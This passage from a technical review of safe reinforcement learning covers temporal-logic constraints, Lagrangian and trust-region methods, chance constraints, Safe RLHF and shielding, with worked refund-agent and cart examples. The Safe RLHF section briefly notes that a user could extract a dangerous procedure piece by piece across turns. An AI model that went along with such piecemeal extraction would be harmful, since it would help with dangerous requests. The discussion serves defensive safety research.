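The learner receives the environment state, the automaton state and the current subgoals. It trains one function, Qʳ, to estimate future reward and another, Qᶜ, to estimate the lowest safety margin the agent will reach from now on. The margin is positive when the agent is safe and negative when it breaks the constraint. The policy picks the action with the highest Qʳ among those with Qᶜ > 0.

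ACQL deals with rare rewards by using hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt as if the place the agent reached had been its goal, so a robot that misses its target still learns how to get to where it ended up.

Because the constraint uses the lowest margin instead of a sum of costs, the developer doesn't have to choose a cost budget. Manganaris and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to an optimal solution when the product has finitely many states and the learning rates meet certain conditions. However, the constraint applies to an expected value, so it is strict only when outcomes are certain. If an action leads to a margin of +1 nine times in ten and −1 otherwise, its expected margin is 0.8, and the policy may choose it despite a 10% chance of a violation.

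The experiments compared ACQL with two other methods on three simulated robots: a point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged "ant". One method combined counterfactual experience with reward shaping and ended an episode at the first violation. The other, the Logical Options Framework, trained a separate skill for each subgoal, with a penalty of 1,000 for every unsafe step. The Logical Options Framework had 5 million training steps per skill, while ACQL and the other method each had 5 million in total. The researchers repeated training with five random seeds. The table gives success rates in percent for the point mass, quadcopter and ant, in that order.

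| Task | ACQL | Logical Options Framework | Counterfactual experience with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach two goals in order | 84 / 100 / 99 | 99 / 99 / 91 | 0 / 0 / 1 |
| Reach two goals in any order | 99 / 93 / 99 | 100 / 93 / 76 | 61 / 0 / 3 |
| Reach a goal, always avoiding a region | 100 / 95 / 85 | 0 / 15 / 9 | 4 / 3 / 4 |
| Avoid a region until the first goal, then reach a second | 60 / 98 / 88 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 / 0 |
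| Keep visiting two goals, always avoiding a region | 63 / 83 / 78 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

ACQL's clearest advantage is on the three tasks with a safety constraint. On tasks without one, the Logical Options Framework succeeds about as often, although it spends much less time near the final goal. Manganaris and colleagues describe ACQL as consistently safe, but the table doesn't fully support this. Its 60% success rate for the point mass has a standard deviation of 54.8 points across the five seeds, which is possible only if three runs always succeeded and two never did. For the endless task, a run counted as a success if it stayed safe and completed a single loop in 1,000 steps.

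Removing either of the method's two main components reduced success. Without hindsight replay, the average success rate on all tasks except the endless one fell from 91.5% to 12.9%. Replacing the lowest margin with a sum of costs reduced success on the safety tasks from 75.4% to 4.6%, even with the best of four cost limits.

The team also trained a policy for a robot arm to visit three points in a cabinet without hitting the wall or the table. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated runs and then worked on the real arm, in a cabinet that matched the simulation exactly. ACQL cannot handle rules that need more than a deterministic Büchi automaton, such as "stop retrying at some point". Like other subgoal methods, it also does not plan beyond the current subgoals.

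### One policy for many rules

ACQL has to train again for each new rule. A formula-conditioned policy instead takes a description of the rule as an input. After training on many rules, it can attempt one it has not seen, which is called zero-shot generalisation.

*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) introduces GenZ-LTL, which gives the policy only the current subgoal, consisting of a condition to reach and a set of conditions to avoid. Training uses randomly chosen subgoals. Given a new formula, GenZ-LTL builds the automaton, lists the subgoals that would make progress, and picks the one with the best estimated balance of speed and safety. If the agent takes too long, GenZ-LTL switches to another subgoal.

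This removes the need to train on whole formulas, but the number of possible subgoals also grows quickly. With |AP| atomic propositions, a direct encoding needs |AP| + 2^|AP| bits, which is 20 bits for four propositions and 1,034 for ten. GenZ-LTL shortens the encoding by merging the sensor readings into one set for "reach" and one for "avoid", because once the subgoal is fixed, a robot only has to distinguish regions to reach from regions to avoid, whatever their colour. This works for coloured regions that the robot senses in the same way. It is hard to see an equivalent for a refund agent, since logging in and issuing a refund require different actions.

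On the more complex unseen formulas, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 95% of runs in a grid world of letters, compared with 82% for the best of four earlier methods. In a world of coloured zones, it succeeded in 98% of runs, compared with 87% for the best earlier method. It broke the rule in at most about 1% of runs.

GenZ-LTL's main failure comes from choosing subgoals greedily. Suppose an agent can satisfy a rule by reaching either A then B, or C then D. If A is close but B is unreachable from it, the agent may go to A and get stuck, even though going to C then D would have worked. GenZ-LTL then reports failure, which does not show that the rule was impossible to satisfy. A timeout also does not show whether a subgoal is impossible or just slow to reach.

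*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate, 2025) gives the policy a sequence of Boolean formulas taken from a path through the automaton, so the policy can prepare for later steps. For example, if a transition accepts the sets of true propositions {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d}, the policy receives the compact formula a ∧ ¬c. Finding the shortest such formula is intractable in general, so the program searches a set of templates and uses a longer form if none fits. The policy outperformed existing methods in a chess-like environment where many propositions can be true at once. But a policy that reads whole sequences may meet longer or more unusual ones than it saw in training.

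### What happens on unfamiliar rules

Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026) measure this effect in *SpecRLBench*, a benchmark with 19 variants of navigation and robot-arm environments. The table shows success rates in percent, first on formulas like those in training and then on unfamiliar ones.

| Method | What the policy receives | Letter grid | Coloured zones | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | The remaining formula | 59 → 1 | 58 → 4 | 37 → 0 |
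| GCRL-LTL | A goal chosen by graph search | 76 → 66 | 85 → 63 | 90 → 82 |
| RAD-embeddings | An encoding of the automaton | 91 → 79 | 92 → 69 | 96 → 75 |
| DeepLTL | An encoding of the subgoal sequence | 83 → 70 | 84 → 71 | 98 → 95 |
| GenZ-LTL | The current subgoal | 98 → 94 | 98 → 96 | 100 → 100 |

GenZ-LTL, the method whose input depends least on the whole formula, loses the least performance. However, the same research group developed both GenZ-LTL and the benchmark, and reaching coloured regions suits the way GenZ-LTL merges sensor readings.

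Long runs are harder for the other methods. On endless tasks, DeepLTL broke safety constraints in 3% to 37% of runs and GCRL-LTL in 18% to 56%, while GenZ-LTL stayed at or below 5%. GenZ-LTL's success rate still fell as the number of regions to avoid increased. Its policy was trained on a single robot, and it succeeded in 69% to 80% of runs when several robots had to satisfy a joint rule. None of these results shows that a policy can handle a new atomic proposition, such as a kind of event that was absent from its training.

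### Checking a finished trace

Checking only whether a recorded session followed the rule avoids most of this computation and data collection. A program can work backwards through the trace, as in the earlier table for the logging rule, and compute whether each part of the formula holds at each step. The any-order rule has 29 parts, counting each proposition and operator, so a 200-step trace needs 5,800 true-or-false values. The program doesn't have to build the 1,024-state automaton, explore, or wait for a reward.

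Checking a session while it runs also takes little computation. A monitor for the ten-goal rule needs ten bits of memory, one per goal, and only has to update its current state. Learning takes more computation and data because the learner may need a different action in each of the 1,024 states.

The labelling function still has to recognise the relevant events. A rule about every order needs a separate check for each order in the session, and a rule that compares sessions can require checking every pair, or about 50 million pairs for 10,000 sessions.

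If the developer uses the verdicts as training rewards, rare feedback becomes a problem again, because attempts that all fail get the same score.

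## How is a learner held to a limit while it maximises reward?

The refund agent's job is to serve customers, and the shop's rules only limit how it may do so. The constrained MDP (CMDP), which limits the expected total of one or more costs, keeps the job and the limits separate. With one cost, the task is to find the policy π with

the highest J_R(π) such that J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R is the expected total reward, J_C is the expected total cost and d is the limit. On the product MDP, a cost can depend on the automaton's state, so a limit can also cover rules about order.

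### Why a fixed penalty is not enough

A simpler approach is to pick a number λ and train on the reward minus λ times the cost. Suppose an agent that handles disputed refunds for a shop can approve a refund at once or check the evidence first. Approving at once earns 1 more reward than checking, because the customer gets a quick answer, but each unchecked approval has a cost of 1. The shop accepts unchecked approvals in at most 20% of disputes.

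If the agent approves a share x of disputes unchecked, its penalised score is (1 − λ)x. The best x is 1 when λ is below 1, and 0 when λ is above 1. When λ is exactly 1, every x scores the same, so no fixed penalty makes 20% the single best choice.

The best policy within the limit approves at once with probability 0.2. Wagner and colleagues note that a policy that depends only on the current state is enough for a CMDP with discounting, though it may have to choose actions at random. Without discounting, even a random policy of this kind can fail. Suppose the best policy takes a certain risky step in exactly 20% of endless runs. An agent with the same nonzero chance of taking the step at every opportunity will eventually take it in every run. To match the 20%, the agent has to choose at random once, at the start of each run, and keep to that choice.

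Fixed penalties are also hard to tune. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalised it for leaving a safe region narrower than the circle. With a penalty of 1, the robot was outside the safe region a great deal, while with a penalty of 5 it mostly stayed inside but never learned to earn any reward.

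### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method adjusts λ during training. It starts from the function

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

Maximising reward within the limit is the same as maximising L against an opponent who sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can push L down without bound by raising λ. If the policy is within the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves J_R(π).

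In practice the multiplier λ has to stay finite. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a large enough bounded range of multipliers suffices if some policy stays strictly below every limit. No policy can do this when the limit is zero and the cost is never negative, so the result does not cover a requirement of no violations at all.

Training repeats three steps:

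1. Run the current policy and estimate its average cost J_C.
2. Update the policy to favour actions with a high A_R(s, a) − λA_C(s, a). Here A_R, the reward advantage, is how much more reward the action leads to than the policy's average in that state, and A_C is the same for cost.
3. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d)), where α is a step size.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty weight on violations, which rises while the policy is over budget and can fall when it is under. The common version, PPO-Lagrangian, performs the second step with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that discourages large changes to the policy in any one update.

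The penalty weight λ takes time to settle. In the disputed-refunds example, suppose x and λ both start at 0. Each round changes x by 0.2(1 − λ), keeping x between 0 and 1, and then changes λ by 0.5(x − 0.2).

| Round | Share approved unchecked (x) | Multiplier (λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 1.18 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 2.00 |
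| 12 | 0.00 | 1.89 |
| 21 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| 31 | 0.40 | 1.02 |

Unchecked approvals increase the agent's reward, net of the penalty, until λ passes 1 in round 6. By then the agent approves 84% of disputes unchecked, over four times the limit. The policy stays over the limit for four more rounds, so λ keeps rising to 2, and the agent then stops approving anything unchecked. λ doesn't fall below 1 until round 21, after which x climbs past the limit again. Over a full cycle x averages about 0.2, but hardly any of the individual policies is the one the shop wants.

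Achiam and colleagues point out that only the policy at convergence is sure to satisfy the constraint. In their tests, the four-legged robot roughly met its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run. The multiplier needed to enforce the limit then rose faster than the actual multiplier could adjust, and the quantity being limited spiked. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 kept a simpler robot within its limit but could substantially reduce the reward.

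The update in step 3 reacts only to accumulated past error, an approach engineers call integral control. The textbook describes a remedy from 2020 that adds terms for the current error and its trend, as in a standard industrial (PID) controller. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also estimates the disturbances that affect the cost so the controller can compensate for them. Both the classic and the PID updates are special cases of its rule.

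Some developers want a limit in every state, each with its own multiplier, so a neural network has to learn the multipliers. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this makes the oscillation worse. To counter it, the paper adds a quadratic penalty that takes effect as soon as a limit is violated, before the multipliers have adjusted.

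### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues' own method, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), tries to keep every policy within the limit during training as well. Before each update, it predicts the cost of a candidate policy π from runs of the current policy π_k:

predicted cost = J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ).

The states in this average come from π_k and the actions from π. The prediction is reliable only if the two policies are similar, because a very different policy would reach different states. Each update therefore maximises the predicted reward under two conditions:

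- the predicted cost is at most d;
- the average KL divergence between the two policies, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ, is at most a small number δ.

The policies that meet the second condition form the trust region. CPO also uses a multiplier, but calculates it from scratch for each update. In the refund example, an agent that approves 10% of disputes unchecked can raise that share to 20% but no further.

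Real predictions contain errors. Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the size of the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the second term is 140. If no step costs more than 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative. Bringing the term down to 1 would require δ to be about 0.0000005, and training would be extremely slow.

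CPO does better in experiments than this bound suggests. Achiam and colleagues tested it on simulated robots. In most tasks they included a safety margin, which added an extra cost when the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state soon was high. Under CPO, the cost moved almost directly to the limit and stayed near it, while the Lagrangian method often over- or under-corrected. For large networks, however, CPO has to approximate its update, and it sometimes exceeds the limit. If no policy in the trust region meets the limit, CPO takes a recovery step that lowers the cost and ignores the reward. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) argues that such recovery is often difficult and may not work well in practice.

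### Costs from temporal rules

*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the Lagrangian method to rules in temporal logic. Its system, PPO-LTL, translates each rule into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and runs it alongside the environment. A transition that breaks a rule produces a cost, weighted by the rule's importance. A rule with a goal keeps producing a cost until the agent reaches the goal. Under the logging rule, each step with an unlogged refund would produce a small cost. The policy receives the automaton's state, and the multipliers rise or fall with the average cost.

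In the driving simulator CARLA, a strict version of PPO-LTL had a collision rate of 0.143, compared with 0.262 for plain PPO. A looser version had a rate of 0.170 and completed 24% of its route on average, compared with 1% for plain PPO. Monitoring the rules added about 4% to training time in a simpler environment and less than 1% in CARLA.

The evidence for the temporal rules themselves is weak. Each result averages three training runs, and the standard deviations for the two collision rates are 0.110 and 0.115, almost as large as the 0.119 difference between them. The results also list an average of 154 collisions for the strict version and 8 for plain PPO, which is hard to reconcile with the rates. A variant that penalised only collisions, with no temporal rules, had a collision rate of 0.193 and completed 27% of its route. In the simpler environment, where a robot moves between coloured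 zones, plain PPO hit walls least often, at 3.7%, against 4.3% and 4.7% for the two versions of PPO-LTL.

### On average, with high probability, or in every run

All the methods so far limit an average. Suppose policy A has a cost of 1 in every episode, while policy B has a cost of 100 in 1% of episodes and none in the rest. Both average 1. Whether they satisfy "cost at most 1" depends on what the limit means. Let C be the total cost of one episode:

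| Meaning of the limit | Condition | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| On average | E[C] ≤ 1 | passes | passes |
| With probability 98% | P(C > 1) ≤ 0.02 | passes | passes |
| With probability 99.5% | P(C > 1) ≤ 0.005 | passes | fails |
| In every run | P(C > 1) = 0 | passes | fails |

A limit on a probability, or chance constraint, is not always the more cautious choice. If the limit on C drops to 0.5 and the tolerance is 2%, policy A fails in every episode and policy B still passes. The constraint also doesn't account for the size of a breach, so B would pass even if C reached a million in its bad episodes. An alternative is to limit conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average of C over the worst episodes. Over the worst 2% of episodes, C averages 1 for A and 50 for B.

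Small tolerances are hard to train towards because violations are rare. At a violation rate of 2%, a batch of 100 episodes contains two on average, and the other 98 show only that nothing went wrong. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the cost of every episode instead. Cantelli's inequality bounds the probability of a high cost from the mean μ and variance σ² alone, whatever the shape of the distribution. To keep P(C > ℓ) at or below ε, it is enough that

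μ ≤ ℓ and (1/ε − 1)σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)².

This test is very cautious. Policy B has a mean of 1 and a variance of 99, so with ε = 2% it passes only if ℓ is at least about 71, even though it exceeds a limit of 1 in just 1% of episodes.

Tangri and Calliess built this test into a version of CPO called Canary. They compared it with ordinary CPO, which received a cost of 1 for each episode that went over the limit. The target was for at most 2% of episodes to go over the limit, and each figure is an average over 30 training runs.

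| Environment | Over the limit, CPO | Over the limit, Canary | Reward, CPO | Reward, Canary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with a limited battery | 3.0% | 0.2% | 203 | 81 |
| Robot that must avoid hazards | 6.0% | 1.1% | 12.1 | 4.0 |
| Grid with icy tiles | 4.1% | 1.6% | 0.96 | 0.67 |

Canary met the target on average in all three environments, though 8 of its 90 training runs missed it, and it earned 30% to 67% less reward than CPO. Assuming a bell curve would have made the test less cautious, but it would have underestimated the violation rate in the two robot environments by factors of about two million and 30,000. Canary's advantage depends on most episodes having some cost, because if nearly all episodes have zero cost, the mean and variance are as hard to estimate as the violation rate.

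### Keeping the remaining budget in the state

To estimate the variance, Canary keeps a running total of the cost in the agent's state, a technique that Tangri and Calliess trace to work from 2011 and 2022. The same idea can enforce a limit in every run. Suppose the refund agent may pay out at most 500 per session. Let b be the remaining budget, which starts at 500 and becomes

b′ = b − c

after a refund of size c. The agent's state is now the pair (s, b). If costs are discounted, the update is b′ = (b − c)/γ.

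If the agent has paid refunds of 200 and 180, leaving b = 120 in the budget, it can pass a new claim for 150 to a member of staff, even though it would have paid the same claim at the start of the session. A reward machine has only finitely many states, but a neural network can take b as an extra input.

An agent that knows b can still overspend, so the shop can add a large penalty M that applies once, when b falls below zero. Suppose no session can earn more than 10, and the best policy that always stays within the budget earns 8. A policy that overspends with probability p earns at most 10 − Mp, so it can beat the safe policy only if p is below 2/M. That bound is 0.2% when M = 1,000 and 0.0002% when M = 1,000,000. The earlier fixed penalty failed because it applied to every unit of cost, whereas this one lets the agent spend up to the limit without penalty.

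The calculation applies to the optimal policy, but an agent that is still learning may often exceed the limit. A limit that must hold in every run also has to be achievable. If the size of a cost is uncertain, the agent must leave enough room under the limit for the largest possible cost, and it must always have a zero-cost action available.

### Tightening the budget during training

A strict limit can leave the learner with almost no reward to learn from. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025) studies an objective in which an episode earns its reward if its total cost is within the budget, and zero otherwise. The method starts with a generous budget. At each step it uses recent attempts to find the budgets at which the current policy would still earn an average reward of at least 0.5, and picks the one closest to the final budget.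 The budget shrinks as the agent improves.

Their theorem concerns a binary tree in which the agent makes H choices between left and right, and only the path that always goes left is within the final budget. An agent that starts by choosing at random finds that path once in 2^H attempts on average, or once in 4,096 for H = 12. With the curriculum, half of all paths are within the first budget, so the agent quickly learns to go left at the first fork, then learns the remaining forks in turn as the budget tightens. The number of attempts needed then grows in proportion to H³.

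The team also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, to solve maths problems under a token limit. On one benchmark, the model trained with the curriculum solved 74% of problems within the limit, compared with 61% for a model trained under the final limit from the start. The original model solved 77% of problems, but never within the limit. Training with the curriculum cut the average response from 138 tokens to 3.

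The theorem is about the speed of learning and does not guarantee that the finished agent stays within the budget. The curriculum also rewards attempts that exceed the final limit. This is harmless when the excess is only extra tokens, but a shop could not train an agent this way on real refunds.

### A budget of probability

SC2, a system by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, enforces rules from a fragment of the probabilistic logic PCTL. Its budget is the probability with which the rule must hold, stored in the agent's state. At each step, the agent chooses how to act and how to divide this requirement among the possible next states. Suppose a rule requires a 90% chance of never entering an unsafe state, and the agent's next action leads to one of two states with equal probability. If the agent can be certain of staying safe from the first state, it needs only an 80% chance from the second,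 because the average is still 90%.

Before training, SC2 computes which requirements the agent can meet from each state. Whenever the neural network proposes a choice that would break the rule, SC2 mixes it with a known safe choice until the result follows the rule. This is a form of shielding, which the next section covers. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the agent uses satisfies the rule, even during training, and that the best policy SC2 can represent is the best of all safe policies.

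The guarantee requires knowing the environment's transition probabilities, at least for the parts that affect safety. For a version of the game Pac-Man, the safety model left out the coins and still had over 100,000 states. The fragment also cannot express "eventually", which the logging rule requires.

The experiments applied a nested rule in four small environments. With probability at least q, the agent had to stay forever in states where its chance of avoiding harm was at least 60%. One environment was a media player that was allowed to choose fast transmission in at most half of an episode's steps. Its state tracks the number of fast steps, and exceeding the limit is treated as unsafe. The published results show the agent's reward for q = 0.5 and q = 0.9, but they don't include measured violation rates or comparisons with other methods. The case for SC2's safety therefore depends on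 the proof and on accurate transition probabilities, which a shop would not have for its customers.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) applied constrained learning to language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compared pairs of replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also labelled each reply as safe or unsafe. The team used these judgements to train a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C for harm, where a positive cost means a reply is harmful.

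Their ideal constraint applied to every reply y to every prompt x: C(y, x) ≤ 0. They considered this too difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average over prompts and replies instead:

E[C(y, x)] + d ≤ 0.

Here a larger d makes the limit stricter. The Lagrangian method then adjusts how heavily harm is weighed against helpfulness. In the resulting CMDP, each episode is a single reply, as in most preference training.

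After three rounds of training, the share of replies that raters judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The adjustable multiplier does not account for all of this fall, because the later rounds also added prompts from people who had deliberately tried to make the model misbehave. The team also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved one objective at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable multiplier.

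The average hides individual failures, as with policy B. With d = 0, nine harmless replies that each score −1 offset one harmful reply that scores 9. The limit also applies to the cost model's scores, and that model misclassified about 15% of test replies in the second and third rounds.

The constraint does not link one turn of a conversation to the next, so a user could ask for a dangerous procedure one part at a time and get replies that each look harmless. Adding up the costs over a conversation would not fix this and could make it worse, because the negative costs of many harmless replies would offset the positive cost of a harmful one. A limit for whole conversations would need costs that never go below zero and a cost model that judges each reply in light of everything before it. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only single-turn conversations and suggest extending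 it to several turns.

Later work has changed other parts of the method. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to models that take images as well as text, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes three more variants. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on the average with a guarantee that holds with high probability, RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO solves the constrained problem with supervised learning. The paper's own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades reward off against cost while the model generates its reply.

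## Can violations be blocked instead of penalised?

The methods in the previous section mostly let a learner break a limit and then raise the penalty. A shield instead blocks or replaces actions that would lead to a violation. The payment system that rejects a third refund is a simple shield that checks only the current request and a count of earlier refunds. Other rules need a shield that looks further ahead, because an action can be harmless in itself but make a later violation unavoidable.

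### When the next step is too late

Suppose a cart runs along a track divided into cells, which ends at a drop. At each step it can speed up by one, hold its speed or brake by one. It then moves forward as many cells as its new speed, which is at most 3. The rule is never to go over the edge.

The cart has five free cells ahead and a speed of 2. If it speeds up, it moves three cells and has two left, which breaks no rule. If it then brakes, it moves two cells, to the end of the track. Braking again cuts its speed to 1, which still takes it off the end. A check that looks only one step ahead would allow the first two moves, after which every action breaks the rule.

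### Computing the safe states

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield in advance from the rule and a model of the environment. The procedure is:

1. Translate the rule into an automaton with a "violated" state.
2. Model the parts of the environment that matter to the rule. The model lists what could happen after each action, and it doesn't need probabilities.
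3. Pair each state of the model with each state of the automaton, as in the product MDP.
4. Remove every pair in which the rule is already broken. Then remove every pair in which each available action could lead to a removed pair. Repeat until nothing changes.
5. In each remaining pair, allow only the actions whose every possible outcome is another remaining pair.

For the cart, the fourth step gives this result:

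| Free cells ahead | Speed 0 or 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | safe | removed in round 1 | removed in round 1 |
| 1 | safe | safe | removed in round 1 |
| 2 | safe | safe | removed in round 2 |
| 3 or more | safe | safe | safe |

With two free cells and a speed of 3, the cart can survive one more step, but only by moving to a state that the first round removed. In the example, the shield therefore forbids speeding up but still allows the cart to hold its speed or brake.

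Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in one or two litres per second, up to one litre per second flows out, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. Three seconds of inflow could add six litres with nothing flowing out, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. The method computes this limit from the tank's behaviour and the safety rule, which doesn't itself mention 93 litres.

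The refund agent's cap and authentication rule need no such foresight. The agent can always reply to the customer without calling a tool, so it has a safe action in every state until it breaks a rule. Obligations can require foresight, for example if the agent must log each refund at the very next step and log entries need an approval code. Issuing a refund without the code breaks no rule immediately but makes a violation certain, so a shield would block refunds until the agent has the code.

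Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield is correct and interferes as little as possible. Correctness means that no run breaks the rule as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. Minimal interference means that the shield forbids an action only if some environment that fits the model could then produce a violation, whatever the agent did next. If the model allows behaviour that never occurs in the real environment, the shield may also forbid harmless actions.

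### Before or after the agent chooses

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. The learner then faces an ordinary MDP with some actions removed, so any algorithm that converges on the product MDP still converges.

A post-posed shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. It can protect a finished policy that was trained without a shield. During training, however, the developer has to decide what the learner should conclude about an action that it proposed but never carried out. If the cart proposes speeding up and the shield makes it hold its speed instead, there are two options:

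- **Penalise the proposal.** The learner finds out that speeding up is bad here without ever going over the edge, though nothing guarantees that the final policy avoids it.
- **Give the proposal the reward that followed.** Speeding up then looks exactly as good as holding speed, so the learner has no reason to avoid it.

With either option, the shield has to stay on after training. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. The learner can then update on each rejected action as well as the one taken. With a list of three, it can learn about as many as four actions from one step, because the shield substitutes its own action if it rejects all three.

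In Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones and often learned faster. A simulated car never crashed with a shield, but without one it was still crashing at the end of training. In a small grid with walls and bombs, a shielded agent reached the highest reward, but an unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe actions never did. The team also shielded a deep neural network agent that played the submarine game Seaquest from screen images. The shield could remain simple because it tracked only depth, oxygen and the number of rescued divers. The shield prevented all violations without changing the agent's score.

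### When any action might go wrong

If every action carries a tiny risk of a violation, the procedure above removes every state, because it treats a one-in-a-million outcome the same as a likely one. The developer then has to accept some probability of a violation.

Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya (2021), in *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning*, aim to keep the probability of violating the constraint low in every training episode, including the first. Their agent must finish a task before the episode ends, and may otherwise explore. The method requires knowing which outcomes each action can have and which of them have a probability of at least 1 − ε, but not the exact transition probabilities.

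Suppose the agent is d steps from finishing and has k steps left. A failed move wastes one step and can take another to undo, so the agent can afford m = ⌊(k − d)/2⌋ failures. If it heads straight for the goal, its chance of finishing is at least

Σ C(k, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(k−i), summed over i from 0 to m,

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the k moves fail. With ε = 0.1, an agent three steps from its goal has at least a 92% chance with five steps left and 73% with three. The algorithm removes any action that could bring this figure below the required level. If no actions remain, the agent heads for the goal.

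The test used a simulated drone that had to collect a package, deliver it and return to base, while earning rewards for monitoring certain areas. The required success rate was 70%, and the drone completed the task in 85.3% of 400,000 training episodes. With standard Q-learning, rewarded only for completing the task, the rate was 35.8%.

The guarantee has a gap, however. Suppose an agent starts at one end of a nine-cell corridor and the goal is at the other. It has ten steps, a 10% chance of moving the wrong way each time, and a required success rate of 70%. If it always heads for the goal, it succeeds about 75% of the time. If its first six moves go well, it is two cells from the goal with four steps left, and the algorithm lets it turn back to collect a reward because its chance of success would still be at least 73%. If one of those six moves goes wrong, its chance drops to about 66%. An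 agent that turns back whenever the algorithm allows it succeeds only about 63% of the time, because the lucky runs no longer make up for the unlucky ones. The proof groups runs by when the agent last had a choice and handles each group separately, but the runs in which the agent never regains a choice are disproportionately the unlucky ones.

Carrying a risk budget from step to step avoids the problem. In the version Goodall and colleagues describe, β*(s) is the lowest achievable probability of a violation from state s, and the risk of an action is the average of β* over its possible next states. The shield allows an action if its risk is within the current budget. The next budget is β*(s′) for the state the agent reaches, plus the difference between the current budget and the action's risk.

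For example, suppose the budget is 5%. An action has a 90% chance of leading to a state with no risk and a 10% chance of leading to a state with a 20% risk, so the action's risk is 2% and 3% of the budget is unused. The next budget is 3% after the good outcome and 23% after the bad one, which still averages 5%. The agent can't use a lucky outcome to take extra risks. SC2, from the previous section, goes further by letting the agent choose how to divide the risk among the outcomes.

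A program that approximates β* by starting at zero and working upwards underestimates the risk if it stops early, and the shield then allows actions it should block. Goodall and colleagues therefore use an upper bound that decreases towards the true value.

### Exploring without a full model

Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020), in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, object that shields like those of Alshiekh and colleagues require a model of the whole environment before learning starts. Their agent starts with limited knowledge of its own dynamics and can observe its surroundings. It explores only within a "safe padding", a local region of states and actions that it expects to be safe, which grows as its observations make it more confident. They compare this to a trainee helicopter pilot who lifts off slightly, lands again, and stays up a little longer each time.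 The agent learns the task from a temporal-logic reward, and the padding limits unsafe exploration during training.

An agent can also learn the model. Goodall and colleagues describe a shield that uses a learned world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next. Before each action, the shield simulates many possible futures and estimates how often they satisfy the rule. If the estimate is too low, a backup policy takes over. This suits environments that are too complex to model by hand, but the shield no longer comes with a proof. If a hazard never appeared in the training data, the simulated futures may omit it.

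### Control barrier functions

Robots and drones move through continuous space, so a program can't list their states one by one. Engineers instead use a control barrier function h(x), which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The controller must keep

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant. (It is not the discount factor here.) The margin h can shrink, but only in proportion to how much of it is left, so a system that starts inside the safe region never leaves it. If h is a robot's distance from a wall and γ is 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at up to 5 metres per second from 10 metres away, but at only 0.5 metres per second from 1 metre away. When the learned policy proposes something faster, the controller solves a small optimisation problem to find the smallest correction that satisfies the condition.

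Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, published in March, apply this idea to rules in signal temporal logic, including deadlines for reaching moving targets. Their barrier is the time to spare:

b = time left − (distance + target's top speed × time left) / (robot's top speed − largest disturbance).

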